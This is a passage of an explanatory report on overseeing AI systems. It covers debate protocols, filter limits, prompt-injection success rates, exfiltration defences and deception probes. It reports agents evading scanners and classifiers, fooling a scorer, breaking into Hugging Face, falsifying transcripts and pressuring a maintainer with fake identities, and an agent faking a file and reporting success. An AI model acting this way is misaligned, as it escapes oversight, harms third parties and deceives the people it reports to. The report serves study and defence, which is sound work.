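where p is the estimator's probability, the outcome is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false, and b is +1 for a bet that p is too low and −1 for a bet that it is too high. In earlier rounds, the estimator's answers about the new subclaims take the place of the person's answer, which checks that its estimates are consistent.

In the prime number example, the estimator can treat exactly one of the ten claims as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but they can't all be true. Suppose a person could check the range that the prover chooses. If the prover picks at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. The estimator has rejected the claim that all ten are true without finding the factor, and the prover can't profit from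 the bet.

### What the guarantee assumes

A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose the number really is prime, so all ten subclaims are true, and the estimator still says that exactly one is false. The prover can win only 0.1 by betting on any one of them, although the estimator was completely wrong about the main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore increase the rewards from round to round, and require arguments to be stable:

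P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any single subclaim is wrong, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. A conclusion that needs all ten subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to 10%. A conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence is more stable. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, which gives a ρ of 4.

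Fragile arguments also make training slower. With ten subclaims in each of five rounds, an ordinary debater who challenges at random would need about 100,000 debates to catch one flaw. For arguments with a ρ of 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to produce a useful training signal.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that an honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim it uses, and that the person's final judgement is correct. If no stable argument is available, the method rejects the claim even when it is true. They consider this the safer mistake, and their guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

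The theorem also doesn't provide a practical training method. It proves that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. Training might find such an estimator by other means, but nobody has shown that it will. The bound on the estimator's size also grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the claim of "comparable effort" to the prover's holds only when each step splits into very few subclaims. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

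### As the gap widens

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight holds up as the overseen model gets stronger. They used Elo ratings, the system that chess players use to compare strength. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Each model had a general rating, taken from a public chatbot ranking, and separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in each of four games. The team used the relationship between general rating and skill at each game to predict how often an overseer would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher in general ability.

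| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Join other players in voting out a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The judge adds almost nothing in Debate. Debate's predicted success rate of 51.7% is by far the highest, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, an overseer acting at random would almost never win. The predicted rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

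These predictions already allow for intermediate models, with each one overseeing the next. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. An overseer then has a 50% chance of success against a model 400 points above it. With one model halfway between them, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With two evenly spaced models in between, each step succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 56% of the time because the extra step adds another chance of failure.

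The games are simple, and the models behaved deceptively because the researchers told them to. In Backdoor Code, stronger models succeeded more often mainly because their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to notice. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about real oversight, but they suggest that a method can improve with a better judge and still fail when the judge is much weaker than the model it is judging.

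### Filters much cheaper than the model

A safety filter on a chatbot is usually a weak judge too, because it has to run on little compute. Ball and colleagues proved that, for some models, such a filter can't distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a long time to solve even with many processors working in parallel.

*Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, explains what "cheap" means here. If the model takes t steps for each token, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps in sequence, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. If ε were a half and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover filters that took well under a thousand. The theorem gives no figure for a filter that is, say, a tenth the size of the model it guards.

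According to the notes, the result also shouldn't be read as a claim about models in use. The theorem shows that, for any ordinary model, somebody could build a modified version on which filters that use little compute fail. It doesn't show that an honestly trained model has the same weakness. A filter could stop 99.99% of the harmful prompts that people send to a real chatbot, and the theorem would still be true. To predict the filter's average performance, a developer would need to know which prompts people send and how the model responds to them, and the theorem covers neither.

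Ball and colleagues reply that seemingly artificial weaknesses can turn into real attacks. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people dismissed as a theoretical edge case until attackers used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. This is a fair reason to distrust guarantees.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows that a filter on a model's answers can fail even with more computing power than the model, if the harm in an answer is hard to work out. One example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. Checking the plan thoroughly could require predicting what happens when the company follows it.

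They conclude that no filter outside the model can make it safe, and that auditors should have access to the model's internals. The probe that Anthropic uses to screen Claude's traffic already reads the model's activations, so the theorem about outside filters doesn't directly apply to it.

### A judge that isn't learned

Mathematical proofs are a bad fit for prover-estimator debate because one false step can ruin the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead submit mathematical claims to a formal proof checker. Lean, a language designed for this, expresses theorems and proofs in symbols with exact meanings, so a program can check that every step follows from the rules.

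A proof checker does not learn from examples, so an optimiser has no learned associations to exploit. Unless the checker has a bug, it never accepts an invalid proof, however many a model submits and however rare valid ones are.

Without such a program, checking new mathematics depends on scarce experts. OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. It later presented results on ten long-standing problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to OpenAI, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the model to write up the arguments, and the model then put them into formal language.

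Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had failed to solve. That number would matter a great deal if a learned judge had picked the ten successes, but it doesn't affect whether a formally checked proof is valid.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, only some of them machine-checked. If each took an expert 20 hours to read, reading them all would take about seven years of full-time work. Machine checking removes much of that work, but someone still has to confirm that each formal statement means what the author intended. For example, any claim about every whole number greater than 10 and less than 5 is true, because there are no such numbers, so the checker would accept it. Mistakes in real formal statements can be much harder to see, especially when a definition differs slightly from the usual one.

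Comparing a formal statement with the intended theorem is usually far less work than checking the proof, but it still takes judgement. Deciding whether a result is new and properly credits earlier work also takes judgement, because a valid proof doesn't settle either question. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results among OpenAI's ten used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

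Formal checking also works only when someone can state the goal exactly. A programmer can specify that a function must return a list in ascending order, and a checker can confirm a proof that it always does. Nobody has an equally exact definition of useful help to an attacker, so developers still use learned classifiers to detect it.

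## Stopping agents from taking data or model weights out

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. An agent that can read private files and send messages can move data out of the system meant to hold it, which is called exfiltration.

An agent can take data or model weights out without its user or developer wanting it to. One cause is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted in something it reads. For example, an outsider might send an email containing an instruction to forward the user's other messages. An agent can also take data on its own because the data would help it finish its task.

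The theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) would be a much larger loss, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's classifiers. The thief could be an outsider, an employee or the model itself, working as an agent inside the developer's systems.

### What changes from chat

Someone building a weapon with a chatbot's help needs useful answers at many steps, but an agent leaking data has to succeed only once. The operator can change a password after it leaks, but can't take back a private file.

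The harm may also be spread over actions that each look harmless. Opening, compressing and uploading files are all routine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt, and the model then disguised the credential to avoid detection.

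False alarms also accumulate over long runs. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. An honest agent that takes 5,000 actions has a 99.3% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.999^5000). If every flag stopped the work, almost no long task would finish. The operator has to either raise the threshold and accept more misses, or find another way to combine the evidence.

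The agent may also know that something is checking it. The model that disguised the credential wrote that it was doing so to get round the scanner. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports its tests of the model released in July 2026, describes another case. A classifier had wrongly blocked an early version of Opus 5, which then ran the classifier itself to find out what had triggered the block and how to avoid it. This let the agent optimise against the classifier with as many private queries as it liked. Anthropic saw attempts to get round classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, not counting any attempts its monitoring missed.

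### How often planted instructions work

Anthropic's card gives some of the most detailed prompt injection results any developer has published. The table shows how many test scenarios an attacker broke at least once and, in brackets, the share of all attempts that succeeded. The models had extended reasoning switched on.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
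|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 (7.03%) | 15 of 40 (2.09%) | 13 of 40 (0.56%) | 4 of 40 (0.18%) |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 7 of 14 (7.14%) | 8 of 14 (5.11%) | 1 of 14 (0.54%) | 1 of 14 (0.25%) |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 81 of 129 (31.5%) | 1 of 129 (0.08%) | 11 of 129 (3.70%) | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards are learned classifiers. In all three settings, probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser setting, a second classifier also blocks dangerous outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both.

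The relevant figure depends on the attacker. For someone who can try 200 times against one company, it is the scenario count, and 4 of 40 is still one in ten. For someone who plants text on a popular page, it is the success rate per attempt, because they get one attempt at each agent that reads the page. If 10,000 agents read it, a 0.18% success rate means about 18 successes.

The browser result is the most favourable one here for learned judges. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios without the classifiers and in none with them. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,290 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.23%. Ten attempts per scenario is also a light test compared with 200.

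A clean result can also reflect a weak attack. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. The later Opus 4.8 failed in more than half of the coding scenarios in the table, most likely because the attack had improved. Even that attack wasn't fully adaptive, because the attacker had trained against earlier models and Anthropic used it against Opus 5 without further training.

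The models themselves have become much better at resisting attacks in other settings. On a graphical interface, attacks on Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 18% at the first attempt and 79% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the latter to 57%. In the comparable test in July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios.

Anthropic also compared different companies' models on attacks collected in a red-teaming competition. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against Luna, a less capable version of GPT-5.6. A single attempt on Sol worked 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 15 would succeed 38% of the time. The measured rate was only 20%, so the successes were probably concentrated in certain scenarios.

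OpenAI's own tests ranked its models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks planted in material the models read succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna. Each company chose its own scenarios and attackers, so these percentages are weak evidence of which company's agent is safer.

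Independent researchers have found the same instability. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML conference in 2026, three leading models attacked three others in 21 scenarios. On the attacker's first turn, 0–1% of attacks succeeded, but the rate rose to 8.3–19.0% when the attacker could see each reply and try again for up to 15 rounds.

Some of that increase could come from repetition alone. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each attempt, who learned nothing between attempts, would still have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15. Either way, a test that stops after one attempt badly understates the risk. The defending models had no memory of earlier rounds, whereas a real operator could notice 15 similar attacks in a row.

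Overall, attacks succeeded about as often against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) as against GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario the rate was 60% for Opus and 7% for GPT-5.4. Across scenarios, the models' rankings had an agreement score of only 0.21, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a company that tests with a single attacking model will probably miss many of them.

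Add-on defences have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* and got past each of them more than half the time. A larger study by Nasr and colleagues later reinforced this result. Those defences and models are now old. The 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI show much lower attack success rates, but those figures come only from the companies' own staff and contractors.

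### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, though nobody had planted instructions for them. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Most had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any solution obtained by cheating,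 so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The theft therefore began as optimisation against a judge, in this case the scorer. The agents feared a check that the scorer didn't make.

OpenAI's technical report shows that ordinary security monitoring raised several alarms.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board |
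| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to a cyber test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert after an internal software server crashed, which led staff to discover a break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No alert about the attack on Hugging Face | Agents took credentials, private data and four private code repositories |
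| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July |

Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection four days later, through an alert about separate activity inside its own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert is the clearest case of a failure to act, since the monitoring worked but people decided to let the test continue.

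The incident is weak evidence about how well learned judges resist agents, because OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. In early experiments, a separate checking model that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was tested on.

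Both claims are plausible, since the agents wrote freely about what they were doing. But OpenAI gives no false positive rate for either system, and those agents had never had to evade them. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

A monitor of this kind also needs an accurate record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, misreporting an action or its result. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may describe different logs. If not, they conflict on whether agents have altered the records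 that monitors rely on.

### AISI's 122 runs

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

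In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by using fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the agents neither escaped a sealed system nor got past a learned judge. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI acknowledged that monitoring the agents themselves as they worked could have caught or blocked the behaviour sooner.

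### Judging a whole sequence of actions

OpenAI's post on long-running models describes such a monitor. The company built it after a model in limited internal use got round its restrictions, including once to publish results on a public website when its user had told it to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that works like this:

1. It reads everything the agent has done so far, instead of the latest action alone.
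2. It looks for signs that the agent is getting round a user's instruction or a safety restriction.
3. If it finds them, it pauses the session and alerts the user.
4. The user examines the work and decides whether the agent may continue.

Evidence too weak to justify a flag on its own can add up, as it does in a naive Bayes spam filter. Suppose an agent takes ten actions that are each twice as common in a theft as in honest work. If the actions are independent, the whole sequence is about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as common in a theft. If one session in 100,000 involves a theft, the sequence raises the chance of theft to about 1%, which is too low to accuse anyone but high enough to justify a closer look. After 20 such actions, the odds are about 10 to 1 that it's a theft.

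An agent could pad its work with innocent actions, as spammers pad their messages with innocent words. Padding should be less effective against a language model that reads the sequence, because it can identify what the actions are leading to, but OpenAI's post doesn't report testing the monitor against an agent trying to fool it.

OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI gave no catch rate. It judged all the misses to be minor. In one of them, an agent explored other machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. Whether that is minor depends on what was on the machines.

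On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. Both can be true because its monitoring had focused on internal coding work rather than research tests. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every task in which a model has tools.

Reading whole sequences is expensive. Many of the transcripts in the METR and Redwood investigation ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or roughly $300 per transcript. Routine monitoring would involve fewer questions and cost far less, but it would have to cover every run.

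The investigators couldn't fully trust the results because they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Pausing an agent can interrupt people's work. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has been tuning it to interrupt people less. The pause also has to come in time. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access on several groups of machines, so a person alerted within half an hour could have stopped most of that. But sending out a stolen password takes less than a second, which is too fast for a person to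 respond to an alert and stop it.

### Permissions

Some security rules, such as "This machine may not contact the internet", are precise enough for ordinary software to enforce without a learned judge, just as software can check a formal proof against its rules.

The simplest rules of this kind are permissions, which limit an agent to certain files, accounts and websites. A persuasive email can't change them, and they work the same way whether an outsider has misled the agent or the agent is acting on its own. For example, if an assistant that summarises documents can't send anything, it can't follow an injected instruction to forward them.

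Cutting off access is difficult because useful agents need it. AISI's agents had internet access because they needed to download tools, and a completely isolated test would have been less realistic. Operators can instead ask a person to approve each sensitive action, but frequent requests would defeat the purpose of an agent that works alone for days.

The software that enforces a rule can also have flaws, and capable agents search for them. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal server they were allowed to use for software packages. OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July and blocked the weaknesses it had found, but agents were on the internet again by 8 July. A rule that doesn't learn from examples can still fail under adversarial optimisation. However, engineers can find the exact fault and repair it, which is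 seldom possible with a learned classifier.

OpenAI responded by adding independent layers of protection, so that one flaw isn't enough to get past them. It now runs risky code on separate virtual machines, restricts network access at those machines and in the surrounding infrastructure, and tries to stop a compromised service from changing its own restrictions. More layers need more maintenance, and an accidental change to any of them can open a gap.

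### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, keeps them apart by dividing the work between two models.

One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model reads the untrusted emails or web pages, but it has no tools and can only extract items such as a date or an address. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each action, the software applies fixed rules, which might forbid sending a private file to an address found in an email from a stranger.

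A planted instruction can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the instruction. It can still make the second model extract a false date or address, so the protection depends on the rules, which somebody has to write for every tool. Strict rules will block some legitimate requests or pass them to the user for approval. The design also suits some tasks badly, such as debugging code, where an agent has to choose its next step from the error messages it reads and can't easily follow a plan written in advance.

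Microsoft's FIDES system takes a related approach. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* says FIDES controls the flow of information to stop planted instructions from working, without relying on a classifier to recognise them.

These designs guard against outside attackers. They depend on the model that makes the plan being trustworthy, so they would do much less to stop agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, whose own plans were harmful. The rules on where data may go could still block some of the harmful steps.

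### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on the amount of data that can leave makes no attempt to judge what an agent intends. It suits model weights particularly well because they are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and the system allows one gigabyte a day to leave:

time to copy the weights = 1,000 GB / 1 GB per day = 1,000 days

That is nearly three years, by which time the model would probably be out of date. The calculation assumes that the thief needs the complete weights and can't compress them. If a compressed copy a quarter of the size were nearly as good, copying it would take 250 days. The limit also has to apply to all machines combined. If ten machines each had their own one-gigabyte allowance, a thief who could use all of them would need only 100 days.

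Limits on outgoing data are hardest to apply to systems that have to send a lot of it for good reasons. The machines that run a popular chatbot hold its weights and also send out its answers. At about five bytes per token, a service that produces 20 billion tokens a day sends out 100 gigabytes. If the limit allowed that much, a thief who could disguise the weights as answers could get them out in ten days. A developer can set a much tighter limit on research machines, which have fewer reasons to send anything outside.

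Limits on how much data can be sent out do almost nothing to protect small secrets. One private archive that OpenAI's agents copied from Hugging Face was 16 megabytes and another private file was 731 megabytes, so either would have fitted within a limit of one gigabyte a day. Passwords are much smaller still. Operators have to restrict where such data can go or keep it away from agents altogether.

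OpenAI's report doesn't describe any theft of weights, so the case for these limits rests on arithmetic. The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI took its first steps to contain them twelve days later. Under a limit of one gigabyte a day, an agent copying a terabyte of weights throughout that period would have got 1.2% of them.

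## Detecting deception over long tasks

A deception detector has to judge what an agent intends, unlike a cap on outgoing data, because intention is part of what makes something a deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give somebody a false belief to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and facts that the model invented without aiming to mislead anyone.

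A classifier that follows this definition has to sort transcripts by what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, but a transcript may not show either. Smith and colleagues say that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour.

### One flaw, three explanations

Suppose a company asks an agent to add refunds to its online shop, with the rule that nobody may get back more than they paid. The agent's code compares each refund with the original payment but ignores earlier refunds, so a customer who paid £100 can claim £60 twice. The agent reports that the limit works and that all the tests pass.

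The agent may have reported success by mistake because it never considered repeated refunds. It may have done so out of habit because training taught it to report success whenever the tests pass. Or it may have noticed the gap and left it out of the report so that the reviewer would approve the work. Only the third case is strategic deception, but the code, test results and report could be identical in all three.

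Rerunning the task under different conditions can help. If the flaw disappears when the agent expects a close review and returns when it doesn't, deception becomes more likely. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably repeating something that has worked before rather than trying to change what the owner believes. Reruns can also mislead, because expecting a close review might make an honest agent more careful.

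### What wrong labels do to training and testing

Suppose testers collect 100 transcripts with flawed code and label them all deceptive, although only 60 are deceptive and the other 40 contain honest mistakes. A perfect detector would flag the 60 and appear to miss 40% of the deception. A detector that recognises bad code would flag all 100 and appear to miss none. Training on these labels would push even a perfect detector towards flagging bad code, whether or not it was deceptive.

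Adversarial testing doesn't solve the problem. Red-teamers look for deceptive transcripts that the detector passes. Against the perfect detector, the only transcripts they would count as successes are the 40 honest mistakes, and retraining on those would make the detector worse.

Smith and colleagues found doubtful labels in the tests that researchers use. One such test is MASK, a collection of prompts that give a model a reason to lie. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, assured the President that his documents were safe and described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When asked who was likely to have written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been writing fiction, with no intention of deceiving anyone.

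A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. If the prompt had really changed Gemini's belief, then "I am Qwen" wasn't a lie.

One way round these problems is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive for making them. Another is to train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. Both still require somebody to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic ones, though they don't argue that the detectors will fail. They are more hopeful about studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

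### Apollo Research's probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained linear probes to detect deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Goldowsky-Dill's team gave a model the same factual statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. The team left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would learn from the model's intention and not from whether the statement turned out to be true.

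The tests were much richer than the training data. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information. In others, the model deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations or plays a character with a motive to lie.

The headline result was that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. In the AISI study *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the catch rate fell to 73.2%.

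The 1% figure also needs careful interpretation. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduced the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, set the threshold using 1,000 samples of ordinary requests, so 1% is only ten samples. Ordinary requests also don't show how often the probe would flag an honest agent under pressure.

Natarajan and colleagues reported that the probes sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and a follow-up study found that they often flagged fiction and harmless role-play. Natarajan's team also trained a probe the same way on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on part of MASK. Its AUC, the chance that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one, was 0.374, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

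### What the probes respond to

Probes trained on examples where a model was told to lie may detect the instruction instead of the lie. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and got AUCs of at least 0.998. But in 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction and given the right answer. In the two sizes where Kumar checked these examples separately, the probes scored them as deceptive just as reliably as the real lies.

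Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the two possibilities. They asked models factual questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. A probe could score well on these answers just by recognising the character's prompt, so the team also placed the true answers after the same prompt as the false ones.

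They also tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience. In one example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which follows the instruction but gives the wrong sum. The table gives AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B.

| How the probe was trained | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
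|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo's main probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Asking the model "Did you lie?" afterwards | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the team's own probe. Its training data included correct answers that broke an instruction, so it couldn't succeed by detecting obedience, and its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its 0.976 when true and false answers shared a prompt is better evidence of progress. The team expects that other misleading cues remain. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 on the shared-prompt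 test.

More varied training data helped Kumar's probes as well. Changes of style, such as talking like a pirate, had reduced the largest model's probe to chance. After training on four styles, probes on two of the models averaged 0.979 and 0.983 on four styles they hadn't seen. The added training fixed the weakness to style, but the probes could still be detecting the instruction to lie.

Different kinds of deception may need different probes. Natarajan and colleagues raised the average AUC across ten data sets from 0.689 to 0.721 with the best single probe, and to 0.797 by choosing the best probe for each data set. They made that choice after seeing the results, which an operator facing an unknown deception couldn't do. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

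The most worrying result concerns models that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as deliberately poor performance at maths, and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that they held the belief they denied. Detectors that read activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 81–85% when a prompt told the original models to lie, but only 50–65% on the models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 50%.

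Across 31 models told to lie, detectors generally did better on the more capable ones, so capability doesn't seem to be the obstacle to detection. But no model in these experiments was trained to evade the detector, so even the detectors' poor results come from fairly easy tests.

### Checking an agent's report against the record

An agent's tools leave a record that testers can compare with what the agent tells the user. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used such records to test nine models on 477 everyday tasks averaging 16 turns. Each task put the agent under some pressure, such as a broken file or an order that conflicted with the user's request.

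In one task, agents had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The dishonest run got the higher task-completion score, so training on that score would have rewarded the deception.

A language model compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent saw and did, and labelled the run deceptive if the report seriously misled the user. It labelled none of Claude Opus 5's 472 runs deceptive, 7 of GPT-6 Astra's 405 and 114 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 459. These labels have firmer support than most because they are based on that record. They don't establish intent, however, so the same label could apply to an agent that habitually claims success and one that planned to mislead.

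Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to find false claims in these runs. They couldn't read the agents' own activations, so they fed the transcripts to a smaller open model and read that model's activations. The probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979, but its catch rate depended heavily on the threshold. The last column below is calculated for 16 turns, assuming independent errors.

| False positives per turn | Deceptive runs caught | Honest runs flagged at least once |
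|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% |

The last column overstates the problem if false alarms cluster in certain runs. Even so, catching every deceptive run could require flagging a large share of the honest ones.

### Training with a lie detector

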